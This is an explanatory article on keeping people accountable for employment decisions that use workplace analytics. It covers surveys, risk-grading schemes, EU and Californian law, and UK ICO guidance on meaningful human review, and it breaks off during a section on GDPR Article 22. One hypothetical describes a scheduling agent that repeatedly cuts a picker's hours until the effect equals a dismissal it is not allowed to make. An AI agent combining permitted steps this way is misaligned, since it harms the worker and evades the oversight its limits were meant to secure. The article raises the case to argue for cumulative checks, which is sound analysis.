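# Keeping people accountable for decisions informed by workplace analytics

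## What does workplace analytics do, and what does it mean for a person to stay accountable?

Workplace analytics is software that turns data about staff or work processes into measures, scores, flags or recommendations. Employers use it to plan shifts, find out why orders arrive late, guess who may be about to resign, and pick out people whose output has dropped. When the software does some or all of what a manager used to do (assigning, monitoring and evaluating work), researchers and regulators call this algorithmic management. The software may use artificial intelligence, but it can also be as simple as a rule that colours a person's name red when their figure falls below a certain number.

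Most of the debate about these tools concerns consequential decisions, which are those that materially affect someone's job, pay, hours, promotion or discipline. Law and professional guidance increasingly let software advise on these decisions, provided that a person decides and answers for the result. The effect of that condition depends on how much is still undecided when the person gets involved.

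### What goes in and what comes out

Five kinds of software cover most of the ground.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation-risk scores | Personnel records: length of service, pay, time since the last promotion, absences, changes of manager | A probability that each employee will leave within, say, a year |
| Productivity flags | Counts of finished work with times: scans, calls, closed tickets | A rate for each worker, and an alert when the rate drops below a set level |
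| Shift scheduling | Forecast demand, contracts, skills, availability, rules on rest | A proposed or final roster |
| Communication maps | Sender, recipient and time of emails, chats and meetings | A diagram of who deals with whom, with figures for how central or isolated each person or team is |
| Process mining | Time-stamped logs from ordering, payment or case-handling systems | The routes that work really takes, with its delays and repeated steps |

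To build a resignation-risk score, the supplier (the company that builds or sells the system; laws also say developer, provider or vendor) takes the records of past staff, marks who left, and fits a statistical model of which facts tended to go with leaving. The model then gives every current employee a score. If the model is a good one, a score of 0.7 for an accountant means that about seven in ten people with records like hers left, but it doesn't show whether she plans to leave.

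Process mining uses system logs in which each line records a case number, a step and a time. Sorting the lines by case and then by time shows the path of every invoice, including any that went back three times for the same missing signature. This is operational diagnosis, which means using the software to find out why a process or team performs as it does, rather than to judge one person. But the log usually also names the user who did each step, so an employer can group the same lines by user and rank people by how slow they are. Whether a tool diagnoses a process or evaluates a person therefore depends on how the employer uses it, and the product's name is a poor guide.

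### A warehouse worker below target

In an invented case, Marta picks goods in a warehouse. Each time she takes an item off a shelf, her handheld scanner records her number, the item, the shelf and the time. At the end of the week, the software divides her 3,060 picks by the 36 hours she worked, excluding breaks, to get 85 picks an hour. The median picker managed 100 that week, so Marta's score, a percentage of the median, is 85. A rule flags every score below 90, so her manager's screen shows a flag and a recommendation to issue a first written warning.

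Marta's manager, Tom, can issue the warning, talk to her first, or discard the flag. The warning would stay on her file for a year, and a second one would start a dismissal procedure. Tom is the decision owner, the named person who makes this decision and must justify it.

Suppose he asks around before he clicks and learns that Marta spent four of her 36 hours showing a new colleague how the aisles work. The scanner recorded nothing in that time, but the hours still counted towards her rate. Without them, she made 3,060 picks in 32 hours, or about 96 an hour, which is well above the threshold. In *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, Konjen (2025) names mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions as work that algorithmic evaluations leave out because it is hard to measure. The essay is conceptual and gives no count of how often this happens.

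Tom's click is the last human choice in the chain. Several came before it:

- The warehouse measures picks. It could have measured errors, or weight lifted, or some mix.
- It divides by hours worked, and so training a colleague looks the same as standing idle.
- The benchmark is that week's median. About half of all pickers will score below 100 every week, however fast everybody works.
- Someone set the threshold at 90. At 80, Marta would never have appeared on Tom's screen.
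- Someone attached "first written warning" to the flag, where "ask whether anything is wrong" would have fitted just as well.

The supplier's engineers may have made some of these choices as default settings. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here the employer), made the rest, perhaps in one meeting a year earlier. Each of those choices affects every picker in the building, but only Tom, whose choice affects one picker, has his name on the form.

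### Accountable, responsible, liable

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its AI principles. Accountability is the expectation that people or organisations can explain the reasons for their decisions and, after a bad outcome, act to get a better one next time. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Liability means adverse legal consequences. The OECD acknowledges that the meanings of these words vary between languages and cultures. They are also used loosely in offices, where someone "responsible for" the scanner data is usually just the person whose job is to look after it.

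Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi give a more precise account, from philosophy and law, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*. They treat accountability as a relation between an agent, who must justify its conduct, and a forum, which supervises, asks questions and passes judgement. For Tom, the forum might be the personnel department, an appeal panel, a court, or a works council (an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation or consent).

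Novelli and colleagues set three conditions for an accountability relation to exist. Both sides must recognise the forum's authority, the agent must be open to questioning, and the forum must be able to limit the agent's power. These conditions are easy to fail. An appeal panel that can read Tom's warning but can't see the scan records has little to question him about. If the panel can see everything but can't cancel the warning, it can comment on his decision but can't limit his power. On this view, someone who answers only to themselves isn't accountable, however conscientious they are.

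Once the three ideas are apart, it is easy to see how a person can carry one without the others:

- The analyst who decided to divide by hours worked helped to cause Marta's flag, and so bears responsibility for it in the causal sense. If nobody ever asks the analyst to explain, there is no accountability.
- Tom must account for the warning although he chose neither the measure nor the threshold.
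- If Marta loses her job unlawfully, the party she takes to court will typically be the company. It may have to pay even if every individual in it acted reasonably. Novelli and colleagues give strict liability (liability without fault) as one case in which an agent is accountable without being morally responsible.
- The reverse happens as well. Tom may know perfectly well that he signed an unfair warning, and no one may ever review it.

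Novelli and colleagues also compare the opacity of AI systems to the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people and resources contribute to a result that nobody can identify which individuals were responsible. The warehouse has this problem even though its software does nothing more complex than division. The supplier can point to the settings the employer chose, the employer can point to the supplier's defaults, and Tom can point to what his screen showed.

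Naming a decision owner fixes part of this, because Marta now knows whom to ask. But Tom may not be able to answer her fully. He can say why he acted on the flag, but he may not know why the threshold is 90. If he can neither find out nor get it changed, the employer is closer to blaming him than to holding him accountable.

### Approving each output, or watching the whole system

How much Tom has to answer for also depends on the system's authority level, which is how far it may act before a person must approve or review what it does. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, describes three levels. At the lowest, a dashboard shows performance figures and a manager interprets them. In the middle, a scheduling tool proposes shifts, which take effect only after a manager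 approves them. At the highest, software allocates tasks or evaluates people with little or no human intervention. De Micheli and colleagues judge that most systems now used by European companies are at the lower two levels, and add that these often make work more intense even when a human oversees them.

The lower two levels are decision support, meaning the output informs a decision that a person then makes. The opposite is a solely automated decision, which has serious effects on someone and involves no meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful here only if a reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome before it takes effect. Courts and regulators have their own tests for this.

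The same software can be used for solely automated decisions or for decision support. If the warnings go out automatically every Monday, the decision is solely automated. If Tom opens Marta's file, asks about her week and then makes up his mind, the flag is decision support. The use is harder to classify if Tom gets forty flags a week and approves them all in ten minutes, at fifteen seconds each. Formally, he made forty decisions, but it is hard to see what he added to any of them. People work this way partly because they lack time and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, which researchers have studied in experiments.

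Approving each output (engineers say "human in the loop") catches different mistakes than monitoring the system as a whole ("human on the loop"). Only someone looking at Marta's own week will find the four hours of training. But if pickers in the heavy-goods aisles are flagged three times as often as everyone else, a manager who reads one file at a time could miss the pattern for years, while an analyst who tabulates a few months of flags would see it in an afternoon. The analyst can also help all the pickers at once, such as by setting a separate benchmark for those aisles.

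The drawback of monitoring is that the person watching the totals hasn't decided any individual case, so when Marta asks why she got a warning, there may be no one who can tell her. Employers have to rely on monitoring for small, fast outputs, such as which shelf to visit next, because no manager could approve thousands of instructions in a shift. But managers can approve written warnings individually, and an employer that gives up this approval also loses the person who could have explained the warning.

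### How common the tools are, and what managers say about them

The best-known figures come from an OECD survey of managers, reported in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). Between June and August 2024, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers said which of 15 types of tool their firm provided. Four types are used to instruct workers (allocating schedules, for instance), seven to monitor them (work speed, location, the tone of calls) and four to evaluate them (setting targets, rewarding, sanctioning, ranking).

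The OECD's follow-up policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of American firms had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more. In Europe, tools that instruct workers (69%) or monitor them (67%) were about twice as common as tools that evaluate them (35%). Employers seem warier of automating punishment than rewards. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had a tool for punishing poor performance, while 23% had one for rewarding good performance.

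Sixty per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions. Nearly two thirds of those using them also had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. Being unable to follow the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health followed at 27% each.

The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because managers were rating their own decisions. The 28% who found accountability unclear are harder to dismiss. Nearly nine in ten managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, a complaints channel or consultation of workers. If both figures cover the same managers, most of those who found accountability unclear work at firms that have a safeguard. The survey did not measure whether the safeguards work, and the OECD calls for research on that.

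The adoption rates need more care. The OECD's definition takes in the mere collection of data about workers, with no processing, so a digital time clock is enough to make a firm an adopter. The OECD acknowledges that this breadth pushes its totals up. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, object that it lumps harmless record-keeping together with intrusive surveillance. Their own survey, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reached 70,316 people by telephone in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and it separated monitoring from management. It found that 37% of EU workers have their hours digitally monitored. For management, respondents said whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that a supervisor would normally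 do:

| What the system does automatically | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars for performance | 13% |
| Ranks workers against their colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions for doing the work | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts when a worker's rating falls too low | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |

This set of numbers is more useful for the question of who answers for decisions about people. Cases like Marta's, where a score feeds into a penalty, are in the lower half of the table, but 7% is still a great many people. The monitoring that feeds such scores also matters by itself. Using the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that physical tracking by camera, wearable sensor or GPS is associated with less autonomy and more intense work, whether or not the workplace also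 uses algorithmic management. This correlation can't show that the tracking caused either.

There is no single figure for how common workplace analytics is in Europe. De Micheli and colleagues compared four surveys from 2024, which found rates of 42.3% of workers, 51.3% of workers, 14.5% of firms and, in the four European countries the OECD covered, 79% of firms. In Germany alone, the share of firms is 16.5% in one survey and 78% in another. The surveys asked different people different questions, and even the ranking of countries changes between them, so anyone quoting one of these numbers should say which question was asked.

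One of the four, the European Working Conditions Survey, also covered disagreement with automated decisions. Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, published the first findings in *A new world of work*. In the survey, 26% of workers said that a computer programme decides some elements of their work. Only a little over half of them, 15% of all workers, said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with an automated decision.

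## Which decisions should be reserved for people?

Employers and lawmakers can either grade each use of software by risk and limit it accordingly, or list the decisions that a person must always make. Grading handles unusual cases better, but a list is harder to argue around. Both methods reserve dismissal for people, but they differ on shift scheduling.

### Four questions about risk

In August 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI, published a detailed grading scheme in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026). The paper updates guidance that the Forum issued in 2023, when most of the software at issue scored or ranked people. Employers now also use generative systems, which write text, and agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal with little human intervention.

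Gray and Rice hold that a system has no fixed level of risk, because the risk depends on how an employer sets it up and what it does with the output. They assess each use on four factors:

- Data and inferences: what the system draws on, and what it concludes. A tool that reads an employee's writing and suggests better grammar is at the low end. A tool that reads the same writing and flags the author to a supervisor as stressed is at the high end, partly because no employee would expect it.
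- Autonomy: how much judgement the system exercises. A fixed rule can ask whether an applicant has a valid driving licence. Asking a language model whether the applicant is likely to be a good driver carries more risk, since its reasoning is hard to trace and it may answer differently the next time.
- Proximity to the decision: how directly the output leads to an outcome. A chatbot that explains the holiday policy is at the low end, and one that approves holiday requests is higher up.
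- Significance of the impact: what the person stands to lose, how many people the output affects, and whether anyone can find and undo a mistake.

### The same reviews, two different limits

Gray and Rice illustrate the last factor, significance, by comparing two tools that both use past performance reviews. One recommends training to employees, and the other recommends candidates for dismissal to supervisors. Gray and Rice apply the comparison only to this factor, but the tools also differ on the others, including some where they look identical.

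The input data is the same, but a manager's comment that someone "should work on time management" is a good reason to suggest a course and a weak reason to dismiss them. Relevance, which Gray and Rice count under this factor, depends on the decision the data informs, as do employees' expectations. Most employees would expect their reviews to lead to offers of training, and fewer would expect them to be used to list people to dismiss.

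The training tool and the dismissal tool may also have the same autonomy, if both run on one language model. When the model's answer varies between runs, the training tool suggests a different course, while the dismissal tool adds someone to the list who wasn't on it the day before.

The training suggestion and the dismissal list differ in proximity because they go to different people. The suggestion goes to the employee it concerns, who knows the facts and can ignore it. The list goes to a supervisor, and the employee, who is best placed to spot a mistake, may never learn that it exists. The training suggestion is also less significant, because a bad course wastes only an afternoon.

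An employer could therefore let the training tool send its suggestions without approval, while the dismissal tool should at most advise. The employer would still need to monitor the training tool, because if promotion panels favour people who have taken the leadership course, anyone to whom the software never offered it will be at a disadvantage. Gray and Rice make the general point that low-risk uses can shape significant decisions later.

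No single factor settles the overall risk in their scheme, and they offer three ways to combine the factors. An employer can score each factor and aggregate the scores, let the highest factor set the level, or escalate whenever any factor passes a critical point. These methods can give different answers. For example, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), a dismissal tool that applies a fixed rule to accurate reviews would score 1 for data, 1 for autonomy, 2 for proximity and 3 for significance. The average is 1.75, just below the middle of the scale, so an employer that averages could treat the tool as fairly ordinary. An employer that goes by the highest factor would rate it 3. A plain average is a bad method for decisions about people's jobs, because accurate data doesn't make losing a job any less serious.

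### Five levels of authority

Once an employer knows the risk, it can set the authority level. Gray and Rice describe five, with examples of how an organisation might assign them:

| Level | What the software may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous authority | A person controls the whole workflow, including whether and how AI may assist | Automated dismissal |
| AI advises | It produces scores, rankings or recommendations, and a person decides and carries out any consequential action | Résumé scores, candidate rankings |
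| AI acts with approval | It prepares an action, which takes effect only after a person approves it | Updating an address, processing payroll |
| AI acts with review | It carries out a limited action, and a person checks it afterwards | Schedule changes, approval of time off |
| AI acts autonomously | It acts within set boundaries, under continuous monitoring and automatic checks | User alerts, generating reports |

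Gray and Rice accept full autonomy only if the action is low-risk or reversible, it remains clear which humans are accountable, and the law does not require a person's direct involvement. They also expect employers to test the chosen level of autonomy periodically and change it when the system or its use changes.

The strictest level rules out software that dismisses people, but it still lets a person choose to use software for help. A supervisor could ask the software for a list of dismissal candidates and work through it. The scheme therefore reserves the dismissal decision for people but not the preparation, when much of what matters in a dismissal happens (which people come up at all, and on what evidence).

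### When one agent does many things

Assigning a level is fairly simple when a tool does one thing. But an agent may read records, write a report, change a roster and email the people affected, and each step can belong at a different level.

Mistakes accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps without error only about 60% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the finished result may not know which step went wrong.

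The other difficulty is that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Gray and Rice therefore tell employers to review such a system as a whole, to make sure that actions needing little human control don't bypass or override stricter requirements elsewhere. Suppose the warehouse that employs Marta, the picker in the earlier example, lets an agent change rosters, with review afterwards, but not dismiss anyone. The agent has learned that orders go out faster when quick pickers get more hours, so it cuts Marta's weekly hours by three, eight weeks in a row, from 36 to 12. She loses two thirds of her pay. Her manager, Tom, sees eight small roster changes, each reasonable by itself. If Marta resigns as a result, the agent's changes will have had the effect of a dismissal, which it isn't allowed to make.

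A rule about single actions can't prevent this. The warehouse would need something like a limit on how much the agent can cut anyone's hours over a month before a person has to approve the next cut. Gray and Rice state the rule against bypassing in one sentence and leave the method to employers. But their advice on data is of practical use here. They recommend restricting an agent to the records it needs and logging everything it does. An agent without access to pick rates, for example, can't use them to build a roster. Employers need to take the same care when one agent controls others, because it can split a task among several agents that each stay within their limits.

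### Where the scheme gives way

The example of schedule changes is weak even without an agent. Most people who work shifts are paid by the hour, so changing the roster often changes their pay. Suppose the software cancels Marta's Thursday shift on Wednesday evening, and Tom reviews the week's changes on Friday. Tom can agree that the cancellation was a mistake, but the shift has already passed. Gray and Rice themselves say that oversight must stop reversible actions from becoming irreversible while they wait for a human. By that standard, reviewing the change after the software makes it protects Marta only if the review happens before her shift starts, which is very close to requiring approval.

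The examples also seem inconsistent. Gray and Rice use a chatbot that approves time off to illustrate higher risk under the proximity factor, but in their table of levels the same approval needs only a later check, while updating an address needs approval in advance. There may be good reasons for this, such as preventing fraud, but Gray and Rice don't give any.

"User alerts" is the example that should worry an employer most. The red flag on Tom's screen was a user alert, but it was also a recommendation to discipline someone, which belongs at a much stricter level. An employer that classifies outputs by format will miss this, so it has to look at the recommended action.

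How close a step is to the final decision is also a poor guide to whether it should be reserved for people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50. The ranking comes several steps before the job offer and is officially only advice, but it decides the outcome for the other 950 applicants. In an endnote, Gray and Rice concede that an early screen can be "functionally determinative" even when it is far from the final offer. The same happens with promotions when a score picks the 20 employees a panel will discuss. A better measure is how many people are ruled out at a step without anyone having looked at their case.

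Staff of four suppliers (Dayforce, LinkedIn, UKG and Workday) contributed to the guidance as members of an expert working group. These companies sell the kinds of product that the scheme grades, including scheduling and recruitment software. Gray and Rice name no union among their contributors. This doesn't show that the suppliers got the examples they wanted, and some of the guidance is demanding, such as the requirement that a person have a genuine opportunity to question and override the system. But the scheme leaves a great deal to the judgement of employers, who assess their own risk, choose how to combine the factors and then pick the level.

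### Lists of reserved decisions

A simpler scheme comes from SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, which published *HR Needs an AI Responsibility Map* in May 2026. Its author is an outside contributor, Dmitry Zaytsev, and an editor's note warns that such posts don't necessarily reflect the association's views. Zaytsev sorts work into three zones:

- AI-supported work, such as summarising policy documents or organising interview notes, is low-risk.
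- In human-reviewed work, AI provides input and a trained person checks its accuracy, bias and context before anyone acts.
- Human-owned work covers decisions that directly affect employment, opportunity, pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal. AI may support the process, but people remain accountable for the outcome.

A busy personnel department could put this map on one page, but the border between the last two zones is unclear, because in both of them the software contributes and a person acts. The low-risk zone isn't entirely safe either. Someone who reads AI-organised interview notes first sees what the software put at the top, and Zaytsev himself warns that AI can shape the information people see before they decide. The map is strongest on ownership, because an employer can name the person who approves each use and the person who is accountable if an AI-supported process causes harm.

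In a December 2025 resolution, the European Parliament asked for a law under which a human would always make decisions to start or end employment, renew a contract or let it lapse, change pay, or discipline someone. These decisions would also be subject to human review. Software could decide on task allocation, performance evaluation and working hours, but workers could demand an explanation and, if they thought the decision infringed their rights, a review.

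Under this list, software could give Marta her score of 85, but only Tom could give her the warning. The list also settles some cases that a risk assessment leaves open. Gray and Rice rate a tool that infers stress from an employee's writing as higher-risk, whereas the Parliament would ban employers from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological states, even if a person makes the final decision.

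The list also has a gap over shifts, because it reserves "any changes in remuneration" for a human but treats scheduling as a separate subject with weaker protection. A court would have to decide whether cutting an hourly worker from 36 hours to 12 counts as a change in remuneration. The list doesn't name promotion, although most promotions come with a raise.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, has the shortest list of decisions to reserve for people. In the June 2026 policy brief *Regulating AI at Work*, he proposes a ban on automated dismissal in all circumstances. For other decisions that software makes or supports, workers would have a right to an explanation, to human review, and to a correction if the facts or reasons were wrong.

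| Decision | Gray and Rice | SHRM map | European Parliament | Adams-Prassl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | No autonomous authority | Human-owned | A person decides | A person decides |
| Discipline | No example | Human-owned | A person decides | Review on request |
| Change in pay | No example | Human-owned | A person decides | Review on request |
| Hiring | Software ranks, a person decides | Human-owned | A person decides | Review on request |
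| Shift change | Software acts, a person reviews afterwards | Not named | Explanation, and review on request | Review on request |

### The case for banning automated dismissal

Adams-Prassl supports some uses of the technology and praises a system at BT Group, a British telecommunications company, that matches repair jobs to engineers. BT designed it with the engineers' input, and it cut costs while leaving them some say over their schedules. But Adams-Prassl treats dismissal differently, for several reasons that rest on different kinds of evidence.

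One reason to reserve some managerial decisions for people is that making them without any human involvement can, Adams-Prassl argues, alienate workers and violate their dignity. If this is right, an employer would owe a dismissed worker a decision by a person even if its software never made a mistake. Someone who thinks that workers mainly want the correct outcome won't be persuaded by this argument, and data on error rates can't settle the disagreement.

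Another concern is the loss of human agency. The worry is that as managers rely more on software, they lose control over decisions and may stop understanding them, and the decisions get worse. This is a factual claim, and the evidence is mixed. Most managers in the OECD's survey said such tools had improved their decisions, and the Parliament's resolution lists greater consistency and objectivity among the possible benefits of algorithmic management. Whether human review makes dismissals more accurate depends on how often reviewers notice the software's mistakes, which researchers can measure.

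The most practical argument for banning automated dismissal is accountability. When an employer buys software from outside, responsibility spreads along the supply chain, but a ban guarantees that at least one named person can be questioned about the decision.

Adams-Prassl adds that existing EU law doesn't close the gap. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts automated decisions with serious effects but allows some, such as those a contract requires. The Platform Work Directive protects only people who work through digital platforms. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates systems as products and gives individuals few rights they can use.

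The best reason for singling out dismissal may be that a later review is a poor remedy for it. An employer can correct a bad evaluation a month later with little harm done, but someone dismissed by mistake will by then have lost a month's income, and may have taken another job or lost their home.

However, a ban on automated dismissal covers only one way of losing a job. An employer can also let software stop offering someone shifts, or let a fixed-term contract expire because of a low score. The Parliament's list covers expiring contracts, but Adams-Prassl's ban on terminations doesn't obviously do so. Neither clearly covers a worker who still has a contract but no hours. A carelessly worded ban would also allow a person to sign whatever the software proposes, which is why Adams-Prassl asks for "meaningful" involvement. The brief also combines the ban with other measures, including requirements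 to consult workers' representatives before introducing a system and to assess its effects every year.

### Do broad limits catch harmless tools?

Employers mainly object that rules written for dismissal software end up covering the office calendar. In 2025 this objection prevailed in California against Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced and a federation of labour unions sponsored. According to National Law Review, the bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and would have required them to give workers and applicants written notice when they used AI in employment decisions. The bill had passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9 (California Legislature, 2025).

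Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. According to HR Dive, Newsom shared McNerney's concern about unregulated systems but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the restrictions might deprive employers of a useful way to reward high performers, and that the bill failed to address actual misuse. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, said businesses would have had to disclose even basic scheduling and workflow software.

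Others had made the same point. In the letter *Veto Request*, state senator Choi (2025) complained that the bill covered low-risk tools and decisions that already involved a human. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the end of a "sweeping approach" and asked for targeted rules instead.

The objection is strong against the duty to notify. Workers who get a notice about every calendar and spreadsheet will soon stop reading the notices, including the one about the system that scores them. The objection is much weaker against the ban on relying solely on software for discipline and dismissal. A shop that uses a program only to draw up its rosters loses nothing under such a ban, and if it starts using the program to dismiss people, the program is no longer innocuous.

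McNerney replied that businesses were increasingly using AI to raise productivity and that workers needed protection from unjust or opaque decisions (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The argument can go further, because "basic scheduling" is a weak example of a harmless tool. Software that decides who works on Saturday also decides part of someone's wages. The four factors let a lawmaker exempt a particular use, such as showing people their own rosters, without exempting everything that a supplier sells as scheduling software.

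California has since moved towards the narrower approach. Kobie (2026) reports in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* that a later state law, SB 947, prohibits dismissal or discipline by software without human oversight. Employers are also divided over the technology. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite a survey in which nearly half of EU employers distrusted AI for staffing decisions, while 42% already used it.

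### The European Commission has yet to propose a law

The European Parliament can't introduce most laws itself and has to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose them. In December 2025 it made an ambiguous request, which members adopted by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that members had removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. But the adopted text still includes a request for "a proposal", once the Commission has assessed its likely effects on competitiveness and small firms. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, had wanted members to reject the whole report.

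The Commission replied on 10 March 2026. It repeated its commitment to respond "with a legislative act" after consulting European unions and employers' organisations, but did not indicate what the act would contain. A parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) called this "real doublespeak". The Commission also wanted to establish how much of the request existing law already covered.

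By most accounts, existing law leaves much uncovered. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the AI Act requires little of employers who use high-risk systems beyond informing workers and ensuring human oversight. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want the new law to guarantee independent human review.

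The promised legislation is the Quality Jobs Act, a wider bill on working conditions. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), a second round of consultation on five subjects, including algorithmic management, ran from 20 July to 28 September, and a proposal was due by the end of the year.

As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had still not published a proposal. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 15 December as the expected date and described leaked drafts, seen by Politico and the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, that the Commission could still change. The drafts would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities, with possible exceptions such as tracking fatigue in high-risk jobs. One draft would also have national governments consult unions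 and employers' groups to keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate. This test is looser than the Parliament's list, which would forbid automatic written warnings outright. Under the draft, an employer could argue that such warnings are a proportionate way to run a large warehouse.

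## What must a person do for a decision to count as human?

On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on how more than 30 employers use software to hire people. The ICO concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, although most regarded their tools as decision support because a manager picked the candidates. The report covers only recruitment, but the same legal test applies to decisions about pay, discipline and dismissal.

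### How the ICO reached its finding

The employers mostly used software early in hiring, to turn application forms, games, personality tests or interview answers into a "fit" score. As the ICO describes in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, they generally told hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and then select people by hand, so a person was formally in charge of every outcome.

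The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers at all. In its example, a manager's screen marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button each time.

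The test therefore applies to the decision about each person, not to the process as a whole. The same manager can make human decisions about candidates rated green and automated ones about those rated red. An employer can't show that a decision was human just by pointing out that a manager always signs off.

Employers buy the software to avoid reading every application. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one recruiter more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The ICO acknowledges the tension between saving this time and having a person decide, and it leaves employers a choice. They can either have a person consider every candidate, or accept that the software is deciding and give candidates the legal safeguards that this requires.

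The finding has limits because the employers talked to the ICO voluntarily, between March 2025 and January 2026, and the ICO didn't audit them. It also doesn't name them or say how many it means by "many", and it didn't study whether any candidate was harmed. On the other hand, employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are unlikely to be the most careless. According to its announcement, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and they committed to act on its recommendations.

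### What the reviewer must be able to do

The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect, or merely applies what the software produced. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), breaks this down further. (The UK GDPR is Britain's version of the EU's data protection regulation, and ADM stands for automated decision-making.) For Tom, the warehouse manager whose screen recommends a written warning for Marta, the conditions would be these:

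- He reviews her case at a point when the review can still affect the result.
- He is able to influence the outcome.
- He has the discretion and authority to alter the decision. If he may approve a flag by himself but needs a director's permission to discard one, this is doubtful.
- He has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. He would need to know, for example, that the score divides her picks by all the hours she worked.
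- He takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Tom has to do this every time. Spot checks aren't enough, because the cases that nobody checks remain automated. It also doesn't help that managers chose the threshold together, because people design a system long before anyone makes a decision about a particular worker. A review that happens only after a complaint comes too late. The ICO also tells employers to keep a record of how the person was involved.

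One of the ICO's examples is close to Marta's case and surprisingly lenient. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement, but doesn't mention whether the manager asked the employee why they were late or looked at anything except the clocking-in data. The conditions above suggest that the manager should at least be open to other relevant facts, such as a cancelled train or a faulty card reader, but an employer in a hurry could read the example as permission to issue a warning after checking only the figures.

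### When software only applies a rule

The test doesn't apply to some automatic outcomes. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a fixed rule that a person set doesn't make a decision of its own. In *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the ICO gives the example of a mandatory question about whether an applicant may work in the UK. If the answer is no, the software can reject the applicant without anyone reviewing the application. But software that works out a fit score and rejects everyone below a pass mark makes a solely automated decision.

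Marta's employer would have a weak case for using this exemption. It could argue that the software only carries out a human rule, because somebody at the warehouse decided that a score below 90 leads to a warning. But the pass mark in the recruitment example is also a number that people can set in advance. The important part is the score to which the threshold is applied. Marta's score of 85 compares her work with that of her colleagues, and data protection law treats the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling.

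Lateness is a harder case. "Late five times" is a count, and a warning issued automatically after the fifth late arrival looks a lot like a fixed rule. But the ICO says its lateness example isn't solely automated because a manager reviews it, an explanation it wouldn't need if the software were making no decision. The draft doesn't resolve this. An employer would be unwise to rely on the exemption for discipline, where the reason for the lateness usually matters as much as the number of late arrivals.

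### Article 22 and the score that was already a decision

The ICO's test grew out of Article 22 of the GDPR, which still applies in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even when an employer relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

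Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and regulators decided early that an employer can't avoid it just by having someone click to approve each decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes British and European guidance that requires reviewers to actually check the system's recommendation and not to "routinely" apply it. In 2023, courts dealt with two other ways around the article.

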